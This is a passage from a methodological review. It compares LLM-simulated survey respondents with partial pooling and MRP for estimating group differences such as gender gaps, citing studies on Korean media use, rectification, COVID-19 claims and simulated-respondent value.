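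The choice of comparisons can also determine whether a study finds amplification or flattening. A model that gives every pair of groups a 10-point difference in the right direction would halve a human difference of 20 points but multiply one of 4 points by 2.5. *Necessary for What?* excluded small human differences, so it could not detect gaps that the models had invented. Chen and colleagues counted spurious splits, which can only be evidence of amplification. The later versions of GPT-3.5 both amplified and flattened gender gaps in their harm ratings, depending on the topic.

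The size of simulated differences also depends on the attribute. Using the same models, prompts and measure throughout, *Necessary for What?* found that differences by household income in the Pew survey kept 0.71 of their human size, while differences by religious affiliation kept none. In the ISSP, differences by ethnic origin kept 0.01. The profiles did not include party, the attribute for which other studies found the clearest amplification. Party differences may be amplified more because people write a lot about what Democrats and Republicans believe, often in exaggerated terms, but rarely about Catholics' views on retirement income. No study has tested this explanation by putting party and the other attributes through the same procedure.

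Models could either amplify or shrink gender differences. As with religion, most women and men are not organised around opposing policies, but stereotypes about gender are common, as they are about party. Most gender gaps among human respondents are also small, so a model that produced a moderate gap on every question would seem to amplify gender differences in most surveys, even if it shrank the few wide gaps.

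## Direct contests between partial pooling and simulated respondents

A researcher with 50 or 100 real respondents could pool their answers across groups or simulate the groups with a language model. Wang, Shan and Ku's benchmark regression was fitted to answers from 800 or more people per question, so it does not show which approach is better when human data are scarce. Kim (2026) made that comparison in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, and preregistered the methods and the rule for declaring a winner.

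### Ten estimators on a Korean media survey

Kim divided the 8,675 people aged 10 and over in the 2024 wave of the Korea Media Panel Survey into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands. Each method estimated what share of each cell used services such as video streaming, social networks and messaging apps. For each sample size from 50 to 800, Kim drew 200 random samples, ran every method on the same samples, and compared the estimates with the full survey's figures.

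The simulated respondents came from an earlier study, *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026). It used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to simulate answers to the survey's questions from about 8,000 invented Koreans, each with demographic details and a short life story, and used EXAONE, a Korean model from LG, to simulate answers from about as many. Kim tested two ways of combining these answers with the real sample. One estimates the simulation's bias as a straight-line function of age and subtracts it. The other shrinks each cell's real data toward its simulated rate.

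The MRP regression had an ordinary coefficient for sex and pooled adjustments for the age bands. It needed no poststratification because the cells themselves were the target. The table shows the average error in percentage points on the six services in Kim's main comparison, with EXAONE as the simulator.

| Method | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cell averages | 13.0 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
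| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Simulation with bias subtracted | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Shrinkage toward simulated rates | 10.3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Sample's overall average for every cell | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 |

MRP had the lowest error of the methods that used only the real sample, at every sample size. With 100 respondents, it was as accurate as raw averages would be with about 384. Raw averages were still less accurate than MRP at 800 respondents, although Kim had predicted that they would match it between 200 and 400.

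With 50 real respondents, the bias-corrected simulation was as accurate as MRP. It barely improved with more respondents, because its remaining errors are not linear in age and more real data cannot remove them. By 400 respondents, it was less accurate than the raw averages. Kim and Cho had found the same weakness with a much larger sample. Using 30% of the real survey to correct the simulation reduced its error from 18.3 points to 4.9 for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE, but averaging the same real answers directly gave an error of 3.6.

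An old survey can be more accurate than both approaches. The previous wave's figures, used unchanged, had an error of 3.7 points, lower than MRP's until the new sample reached 800. But that wave had 9,699 respondents, and when Kim cut it to the same size as the new sample, its error was higher than MRP's every time.

These outcomes measure media use rather than opinion, which probably helps the simulations. Wang, Shan and Ku found that models reproduced group differences in circumstances much better than group differences in attitudes. Media use also differs a great deal by age. Predicting the same rate for every cell is off by about 11 points, which implies a standard deviation between cells of roughly 14 points, compared with 5 in the earlier policy-support example. When groups differ less, the overall average is a better guess, so a simulation has to be more accurate to improve on it.

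*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) reports a simpler comparison that did use opinions. It asked six models 15 questions about economic views and well-being from the World Values Survey, and compared their averages with those of small random samples of people, without any pooling. One person's answer was closer to the population average than the model's average in 47.5% of cases. That share rose to 60.8% for the average of two people, over 86% for 16 people, and 97.6% for 128. These percentages don't show how much closer the better estimate was, and they concern overall averages, so they do not show how well either source measures the gap between two groups.

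### Groups with no respondents

Simulation seems most useful for a group that a survey missed entirely. To test this, Kim removed each cell in turn from the real sample and estimated it from the other 13 cells, the simulation, or both.

Shrinking toward the simulated rate did badly. The average error was 14.42 points with 50 respondents and 14.43 with 800. The formula shows why the extra 750 people made no difference:

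estimate = (y + κ × p) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of respondents in the cell, y is how many of them use the service, p is the simulated rate, and κ is the number of respondents the simulated rate counts for. This is partial pooling toward the simulated rate, with a weight of n / (n + κ) on the cell's own data. For a removed cell, n and y are both zero, so the estimate is κ × p / κ = p. Data from other cells can change κ, but this doesn't affect the estimate because κ cancels out.

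A fixed target for each cell is therefore only as accurate as its source. With 800 respondents, guessing the average of the remaining sample would have given an error of 12.1 points, lower than the error from EXAONE's rates. The same applies to any source. When Kim used the previous wave's rates as targets, the estimates for removed cells were those same rates, whatever the sample size.

MRP's error for removed cells fell from 11.09 points with 50 respondents to 4.59 with 800. If the sample has no women in their twenties, the regression combines the age adjustment for people in their twenties, estimated from the men, with the difference between women and men in the other age bands. Both estimates become more precise as the sample grows. The error of a simpler form of pooling, which ignores sex and age and draws all the cells toward one common value, fell only from 14.2 to 12.6. Kim removed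 one cell at a time, so MRP always had data on the other sex at the same age. Removing a whole age band would be a harder test.

The bias-corrected simulation was the only registered use of simulated answers that came close to beating MRP on removed cells. With 50 respondents and EXAONE as the simulator, its error was on average 1.56 points lower than MRP's, and it was more accurate in about 93% of draws. This did not meet the registered rule, which required the middle 95% of the differences to exclude zero. With 400 or more respondents, MRP was clearly better.

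Part of the simulation's error came from a mismatch in age. The personas included nobody under 19, so the simulated teens were all 19. The survey's teens were aged 10 to 19, and only 15.5% of them were 19. The simulated rates for this band differed from the survey's by 11.8 points, but were within 7.5 points of the rates among real 19-year-olds. Without the two teenage cells, the simulation's advantage at 50 respondents grew to 2.5 points, enough to meet the registered rule. The advantage shrank to 1.0 point, and was no longer clear, against a stronger version of MRP that treats neighbouring age bands as similar and lets the gender gap vary by age. Kim made both changes after seeing the main results.

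MRP's uncertainty estimates were too small. When every cell was in the sample, its 95% intervals contained the full survey's figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not remove the errors from the regression's simplifying assumptions. Coverage was lowest, at 68%, in cells where almost everyone or almost no one used a service. Some of the shortfall may arise because Kim fitted the regression to unweighted answers and compared its estimates with weighted ones. A researcher who called a simulated group average wrong whenever it fell outside MRP's interval would still reject correct averages too often.

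### Letting the human data scale the simulation

After the registered contest, Kim built a hybrid that uses the simulated rates as a predictor inside MRP. This is the role that housing values and tax data played in Fay and Herriot's income estimates. The regression becomes

log-odds of use = baseline + sex effect + age effect + γ × (simulated log-odds − average simulated log-odds)

The regression estimates the coefficient γ from the cells that have real respondents. If γ is 0, the simulation has no influence. If γ is 1, the regression adds the simulated differences between cells at full size. Values between 0 and 1 shrink those differences, values above 1 stretch them, and negative values reverse them. Suppose the simulated rates in two cells are 80% and 50%. If γ is 0.5 and the cells don't otherwise differ, a 50% rate in the second cell would imply a rate of about 67% in the first.

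For two cells of the same age, the age effect cancels, which leaves

gender gap = sex effect + γ × simulated gender gap

with all three terms in log-odds. Ordinary MRP gives every age band the same gender gap. The hybrid lets the gap vary with age in the way the simulation suggests, but only as far as the real data support it. A simulation that doubled every gap would do no harm if the data were good enough to put γ at 0.5. An error that is the same in every cell does no harm either, because the formula subtracts the average.

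These are the average errors for removed cells, in percentage points:

| Method | 50 people | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRP as registered | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Stronger MRP | 9.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Hybrid with EXAONE | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Hybrid with Gemini | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

With Gemini's answers, the hybrid clearly beat the registered MRP at every sample size. It also beat the stronger MRP, by 1.5 points with 50 respondents and 0.6 with 400. With EXAONE's answers, it did no better than the stronger MRP, so a better regression could have replaced that simulation. When every cell could be sampled, the only clear gain was 1.7 points, with Gemini's answers and 50 respondents.

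Gemini had been the worse simulator when Kim subtracted its bias directly, so a model's accuracy in one use does not predict its accuracy in another. Kim and Cho found that Gemini's errors followed an age stereotype, while EXAONE's were consistent with a tendency to answer yes. The hybrid uses only the simulation's pattern across cells, and Gemini's pattern evidently contained more information that the regression lacked than EXAONE's did.

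The hybrid is exploratory, because Kim designed it after seeing how the registered methods had performed, and it has been tested on only one survey, with 14 cells. Its intervals were no better than MRP's. One safeguard was fixing the prior distribution for γ using artificial data before running the hybrid on the survey. The prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, so it pulls γ toward zero, where the hybrid ignores the simulation. With a standard deviation of 1, a simulation unrelated to the truth raised the error by 0.6 to 0.7 points in samples of up to 100. The narrower prior reduced that increase to between 0.06 and 0.31 points.

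Kim does not report the fitted values of γ, so the study doesn't show whether the simulated differences between cells were too large. Even a low γ would be ambiguous, because the sex and age effects already account for much of the variation between cells, and because γ, like the slope discussed earlier, also falls when the simulated differences are between the wrong cells.

### Corrections that leave the gap alone

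Kim used simulated answers to inform a regression fitted to real people. Gordon and colleagues at Prolific, an online platform that recruits human participants, did the reverse by applying MRP to simulated respondents. They surveyed 996 Americans and simulated the same sample. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, giving the model each person's demographics produced about three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking it directly for the overall distribution. Asking each persona for probabilities instead of a single answer cut the error by 35% to 48%, but MRP could not remove the remaining error. Prolific has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

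The result is unsurprising, since poststratification changes only the mix of people. It can even make the overall figure worse, as in an example from Hou and Wang. In a population of two equally large groups, 30% of one and 70% of the other hold a view. A model estimates these figures at 40% and 80%, and 70% of the simulated sample comes from the first group. The simulated total is 52%, close to the true 50%, because the two errors nearly cancel. Correcting the mix raises the total to 60% and leaves the gap between the groups at 40 points. The regression step cannot help much either, because a large simulated sample has little sampling noise to remove.

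Correcting the answers themselves requires some from real people. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, first released in 2025, tested a method called rectification with 100 human answers per question. Its estimate of a population average can be written as

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for everyone else − simulated average for the people surveyed)

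If the model's answers are all too high by the same amount, the error cancels inside the brackets, leaving the model's prediction of how the people surveyed differ from everyone else. The coefficient λ sets how much weight that prediction gets, and the researchers chose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. Hou and Wang show that the best value is the slope from regressing human answers on simulated ones, reduced slightly if the simulated sample is small.

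The chosen values of λ were low, averaging 0.15 for a question about diet, 0.3 for one about living standards and 0.05 for one about the US Supreme Court. Simulated differences between people therefore had to shrink by 70% to 95% to be useful. These differences are between individuals and include random variation in the model's answers, so gaps between groups were not necessarily too wide by the same factor. The four models were also small or old, and GPT-4o mini was the best known.

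Krsteski and colleagues report that rectification cut the average error from between 35% and 86% of the true value to below 6%. Most of that improvement came from the 100 human respondents, since an estimate with λ near zero is almost the same as their average. The simulation added some precision, equivalent to at most 14 more respondents for every 100 on the diet question and between 1 and 6 on the two opinion questions. Using the simulated answers at full strength, with λ set to 1, made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone. In Kim's comparison, pooling 100 answers was equivalent to adding nearly 300 respondents, but that was for 14 separate cells, where pooling can help much more than it can with a single overall average.

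A correction to the overall average can also fail to correct the gender gap. Krsteski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on real answers from earlier dietary data, then shifted all its answers to match the rectified average. The error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Shifting every answer by the same amount does not change the gap between women and men. Correcting that gap would require comparing human and simulated answers separately for each sex, with only half the human sample available for each.

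Fine-tuning can change group differences, but not always for the better. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning on a subject close to the main case here. In May 2020, 1,466 South Koreans judged the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. The researchers used 74 of them as a pilot sample and simulated the rest. They measured how strongly 12 characteristics, including gender, age and political orientation, correlated with the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

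| Method | Correlations in the right direction | Average size relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 7 of 12 | 1.07 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 10 of 12 | 1.48 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, all claims at once | 7 of 12 | 0.56 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, one claim at a time | 11 of 12 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned, answers as text | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with a separate classifier for the answers | 11 of 12 | 1.28 |

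The correlations in the first row are nearly the right size, but their direction is correct little more often than chance. The two fine-tuned versions used the same small model and the same 74 people, yet one roughly halved the correlations and the other inflated them by 28%. Some of that inflation could come from a narrower spread of answers, since a correlation depends on spread. Each result comes from a single run with one pilot sample, and the study does not report the correlation with gender separately.

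Choi and colleagues also applied rectification. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the false claims 2.04 for accuracy on average. The four prompting methods gave averages from 1.77 to 2.06 before rectification and 2.11 or 2.12 after it. Rectification had apparently replaced the simulation's average with something close to the pilot sample's, which was slightly too high by chance. This improved the estimate from the prompt that had been furthest off and made the other three worse.

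### One scaling factor for many differences

If a model exaggerates differences consistently, a single factor learned from past human data could correct new estimates. The best-known evidence comes from a study that Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues circulated in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2026, in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of treatments in US survey experiments. Hou and Wang report that the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the observed effects but a slope of 0.56. When GPT-4 predicted that one treatment would work 10 points better than another, the observed difference was typically 5.6 points.

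If the effects average about zero, these two figures imply that the predictions were about 1.5 times as spread out as the observed effects. Multiplying every prediction by 0.56 would then reduce the typical error by nearly 40% without changing the order of the treatments. In the same archive, Hou and Wang counted GPT-4's effects as larger than the human effects only about half the time. The two results are compatible because noise makes many small human effects look bigger than they are, while a minority of very large predictions can flatten the slope.

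The factor of 0.56 may not apply to other material. In a second set of larger experiments, the correlation was only 0.39, and a weaker correlation generally calls for more shrinkage. The factor also comes from treatment effects, so it is not a correction for gender gaps.

The same approach could work for rumours, with Kim's γ applied to gaps between women and men across claims instead of age bands. The researcher would survey people about a set of claims, estimate the line

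expected human gap = intercept + γ × simulated gap

and use it to predict the gap on claims that nobody has rated. Where human ratings do exist, partial pooling would shrink the observed gap toward this line instead of toward the topic mean.

For example, suppose the intercept is 0.1 points, γ is 0.5, and true gaps vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new claim with a simulated gap of 0.8 has a predicted gap of 0.5. If 50 women and 50 men then rate it and their averages differ by 0.9, with a standard error of 0.3, the pooling weight is 0.31 and the estimate rises to 0.62.

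Estimating γ would take a moderate amount of human data. If the simulated gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, 50 claims, each with 50 ratings from men and 50 from women, would give a standard error of about 0.13 for γ. That is enough to distinguish a model whose gaps should be halved from one whose gaps need no correction. If the same people rate every claim, their general tendencies would shift the intercept but not γ.

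## Where the comparison with partial pooling breaks down

Shrinkage corrects sampling error, but most of a model's error comes from its learned associations with the words "woman" and "man". Multiplying simulated gaps by a factor such as γ therefore resembles ordinary shrinkage but mainly addresses a different kind of error.

### What repeated prompting removes

Suppose a researcher asks a model k times as a woman and k times as a man, then subtracts one average from the other. The expected squared error of the simulated gap has two parts:

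squared error = bias² + (variance of the gap from one pair of answers) / k

The bias is the difference between the true gap and the gap that endless runs of the model would produce. If the true gap is 0.3 points and the model's is 0.8, the bias is 0.5 points. Suppose also that the model's repeated answers in each role have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 among people of the same sex.

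| Answers per sex | Typical error, survey of people | Typical error, model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Running this model more times would never make it more accurate than a survey of 18 women and 18 men. Amin and colleagues found a similar limit when models estimated how many women would call a comment toxic. A single estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels, and further runs of the same model added little accuracy.

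Using several models helps only if they make different errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen models with samples of real respondents. A model is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 20 people. On 961 older survey questions, each model was worth between 6 and 23 respondents. All sixteen together were worth 25, but would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated.

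Using the whole public's answer for both women and men, as if they agreed, gave a better estimate of each sex's opinion than the best model did. The model was as accurate as a survey of 34 respondents of that sex, while the public's answer was as accurate as a survey of 179. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, surveys of those sizes have typical errors of 8.6 and 3.7 percentage points.

### Errors that cancel in a gap

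Those errors are in each sex's average, and any error the two averages share cancels in the gap between them. If the two errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, the squared error of the gap is 2(1 − ρ) times that of each average, so the gap is more accurate than the averages whenever ρ is above 0.5.

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured this cancellation for differences between countries, using six models, 60 opinion questions and 12 countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. With a correlation of 0.65, the typical error for a difference between countries should be 0.84 times the error for a single country. The observed errors were 16.6 percentage points for differences and 19.9 for single countries, a ratio of 0.83. Some of the error does cancel, but an error of 16.6 points would still obscure most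 gender gaps.

A model's errors for women and men in one country are probably more correlated than its errors for two countries. Bang and colleagues do not report that correlation, but they tested its consequence. They gave Claude Fable 5.2 the public's real answer to a question and asked how twenty demographic and political groups had answered. With that information, the model's estimates were worth 163 respondents from a group, up from 27, and they were more accurate than the public's answer for every kind of group. The model therefore had some real information about how groups differ, but errors in its estimates of the overall level had hidden it.

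A bias can also behave like noise when a researcher looks across many questions. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) found that models' answers had a strong bias and little variance on each topic, and that the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. Let B be the variance of a model's errors in the gap across claims, after subtracting the average error. If these errors are unrelated to the true gaps, the best multiplier for a simulated gap is

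A / (A + B)

where A is the variance of the true gaps. This is the pooling weight with B in place of the sampling variance V. An analyst can calculate V from the number of respondents, but can learn B only by comparing the model with people on similar questions. The analogy survives the objection in this limited form, and it offers nothing to a researcher who has no human answers.

### Groups that are rare in the training text

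Partial pooling moves a group's estimate furthest when the survey reached few of its members. A language model might do something similar for groups that seldom appear in its training text. It might also give the majority's view or repeat a stereotype.

Suppose 52% of an ethnic majority supports a policy, compared with 30% of a minority that makes up 9% of the population. The public average is then 50%. Partial pooling would estimate the minority's support at somewhere between 30% and 50%. A language model that gave the majority's view instead would estimate 52%, and one that relied on a stereotype could estimate 10% or 70%. Heavy shrinkage is almost impossible to distinguish from giving the majority's view here, because the majority largely determines the public average.

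The World Values Survey study by Taday Morocho and colleagues found the largest effects of persona prompting in small groups. They compared two small models with more than 2,300 Americans on 31 questions, running each prompt once. Adding eight personal attributes to the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's share of exact matches from 33.6% to 39.5% among the four farm owners, but only from 40.3% to 40.7% among the 1,502 white respondents. The farm owners' share has a standard error of at least 4 points, so the larger shift may be due to chance. Exact matches also don't show whether an answer moved toward the public average, the majority or a stereotype.

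The figures for larger groups are more informative. Without a persona, Qwen's answers matched those of white respondents 40.3% of the time and Black respondents 35.2%. Adding a persona closed only about a quarter of this gap. The gap without a persona fits earlier research, summarised in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, in which models' default answers leaned toward the majority view. But people who agree with one another are also easier to match, so the gap could partly reflect how varied each group's answers were.

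Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested eight models on 15 Pew surveys and corrected for sampling noise in the human figures. The raw error for Republican atheists looked unusually high at 27.7 points. Sampling noise accounted for 9.9 points, and the remaining 17.8 were below the average for common identity combinations. Across all profiles, rare combinations were no harder to simulate than common ones.

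Their results do show something like a default to the majority group. When a persona had two attributes, the models mostly answered as if it had only one. GPT-4o-mini dropped Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish identities about 20 percentage points more often than their influence on real opinion justified, and kept white identity 16 points more often. Partial pooling would do the reverse with race and religion. It shrinks estimates least where groups truly differ most, and the human respondents differed more by race and religion than by any other attribute.

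Other evidence suggests that the models draw on stereotypes. Shrinkage can move a group toward the common value but not past it. In *Necessary for What?*, when the models produced a clear difference between Americans of different ethnic origins, that difference was in the wrong direction almost half the time. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) asked five models to describe themselves as members of various groups. Up to 10.5% of the descriptions by Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

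The models seem to lack information about small groups, whatever they fall back on instead. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) built personas from real people's answers to 80% of a survey's questions and simulated answers to the rest. Compared with personas that state a single attribute, these helped most for the smallest groups. The study compared both methods with the same human figures, so noise in those figures is unlikely to explain the advantage.

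None of these studies counted how often a group appears in the training text. A more direct test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Researchers would count the passages in which members of each group express opinions and, separately, those in which outsiders describe the group. They would then compare each group's simulated distance from the public average with its true distance, after removing sampling noise. If models pool, simulated distances should be too small for rare groups and approach the true distances as text becomes more plentiful, and simulated groups should nearly always fall on the correct side of the average. If models rely on stereotypes, rare groups should be placed too far from the average or on the wrong side of it, and their positions should follow what outsiders write. Testing whether models pull groups toward the majority's view instead of the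 public average requires questions on which the two differ widely.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) offers a precedent for the counting. It checked whether a model's word predictions differed between patient groups in the same direction as the frequency of those words in the groups' clinical notes.

### Groups unlike the rest

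Partial pooling assumes that the groups' true averages come from one distribution. Suppose true support for a policy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points in a large number of groups, but is 20% in one religious minority. If a survey reaches 50 members of that minority, the sampling variance is 32 squared points, the minority's own survey result gets a weight of 0.44, and the pooled estimate will average 37%. A model that correctly answered 20% would appear to more than double the minority's distance from the public, because the true distance is 30 points and the pooled estimate puts it at 13 on average.

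With only 20 groups, the outlier also affects the others by raising the estimated variance between groups from 25 to about 66. The outlier's own estimate improves to about 29%, but the weight on the raw average of an ordinary group of 50 rises from 0.33 to 0.57, which leaves too much noise in the other 19 estimates.

The same thing can happen with rumours. In the ratings collected by Neumann and colleagues, health claims had an average gender gap of almost zero. Suppose a new rumour about a drug for pregnant women has a true gap of 1.5 points. If the rumour has about ten ratings and the true gaps on health claims have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the pooling weight is 0.2 and the pooled gap averages 0.34 points. A model that gave the correct gap would appear to exaggerate it more than fourfold.

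A better prediction can solve the problem. If the regression includes religion, or an indicator for claims about pregnancy, the estimate shrinks toward a more suitable value. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that such predictions work surprisingly well for combinations of attributes. The opinions of Black Republicans, for example, differ from the public's by roughly the difference for Black respondents plus the difference for Republicans. Measured by squared distance, groups defined by three attributes were 2.5 times as distinctive as groups defined by one, but adding the single-attribute differences accounted for the increase. Adding the true differences for single attributes predicted the answers of two-attribute groups with an average error of 6 points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o-mini. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that researchers should compare simulations with MRP, which relies on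 the same additive structure.

The evidence for additivity comes from groups with at least 100 respondents in US surveys from 2017 to 2021, so we can infer little from it about very small minorities. Addition also requires a good estimate for each attribute, which a survey with a dozen Muslim respondents cannot provide. In *Necessary for What?*, the regression retained between 45% and 67% of the typical human difference by religion or ethnic origin. Some of the lost difference was probably noise, but the figures suggest how much of a group difference a pooled benchmark could remove.

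Pooling cannot correct an unrepresentative sample either. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, applied MRP to social media accounts before the 2020 US election and had to add a separate correction for bias in their online samples.

### Selective reporting as a possible cause

Models might exaggerate gaps because people write more about differences than about similarities. For example, a finding that women and men agree is less likely to be published or make headlines than a finding that they disagree. No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis for simulated survey answers.

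Selective reporting could have a large effect. Suppose the true gender gap on a question is 3 percentage points and many studies each survey 200 women and 200 men. About 9% of the studies would find a statistically significant gap, and those gaps would average 12 points, four times the true figure. A model that learned only from the significant results would learn a greatly inflated gap. In the earlier example, a 10-point difference grew only to about 14, so selective reporting should exaggerate small gaps most.

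One result from the tests by Rennard and Xypolopoulos fits this prediction. Women's and men's answers differed from the public's by an average of 3.9 points among people and 7.4 points in GPT-4o-mini. For race, where the human differences were larger, the average was 8.0 points in both. But randomness in the model's output would produce the same pattern, because noise also inflates small differences most. On one survey, two runs of the same prompt differed by about 12 points, more than the simulated difference for gender.

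Selective reporting doesn't explain other findings well. It should exaggerate religious and ethnic differences too, yet many models flatten them. GPT-3.5's gender gaps also changed sharply between versions presumably trained on much the same text. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did find that two open models neglected race and religion before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the training text matters, but in that case it suppressed differences.

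Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the gender gaps reported in a public training corpus with the gaps in complete surveys on the same questions. If selective reporting is responsible, then among questions with the same true gap, the model's gap should be larger where the reported gap is larger. The model's gaps should also be closer to the true gaps on questions for which the corpus contains full survey tables.

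### When to use the benchmark

The benchmark is suitable for judging a model's gaps across similar claims. It requires human ratings of at least several dozen claims, because women and men are only two groups and the variance has to come from the claims. The ratings should come from a large, reasonably representative sample, with a record of who rated what. The researcher should compare the simulated gaps with the estimated true spread, not the raw one, and should run the model enough times to make its randomness negligible. In the earlier example, 100 runs per sex would leave a random error of about 0.07 points in each gap.

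Applying the result to new claims also requires assuming that the model's errors on them resemble its errors on the old ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) bases its method on this assumption and tests the method on the American National Election Studies, using a model's errors on 33 questions from 2016 to correct its answers to 33 questions from 2020. A factor learned from rumours about tax and sport would work poorly for rumours about abortion. It would also need checking whenever the provider updates the model.

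The benchmark is unsuitable for judging a single claim. Even for the best model that Bang and colleagues tested, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the squared error, so good average performance is weak evidence that any one answer is accurate. A pooled estimate is also an unfair standard for a minority known to be distinctive, or for one with no respondents, whose estimate is entirely a prediction. Such groups need a larger sample of their own. Bang and colleagues likewise recommend keeping full human samples for populations underrepresented online, for which even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

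Agreement between models cannot replace human data. Zerhoudi excluded the 20% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Of the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 55% were still wrong by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 64% before the exclusion.
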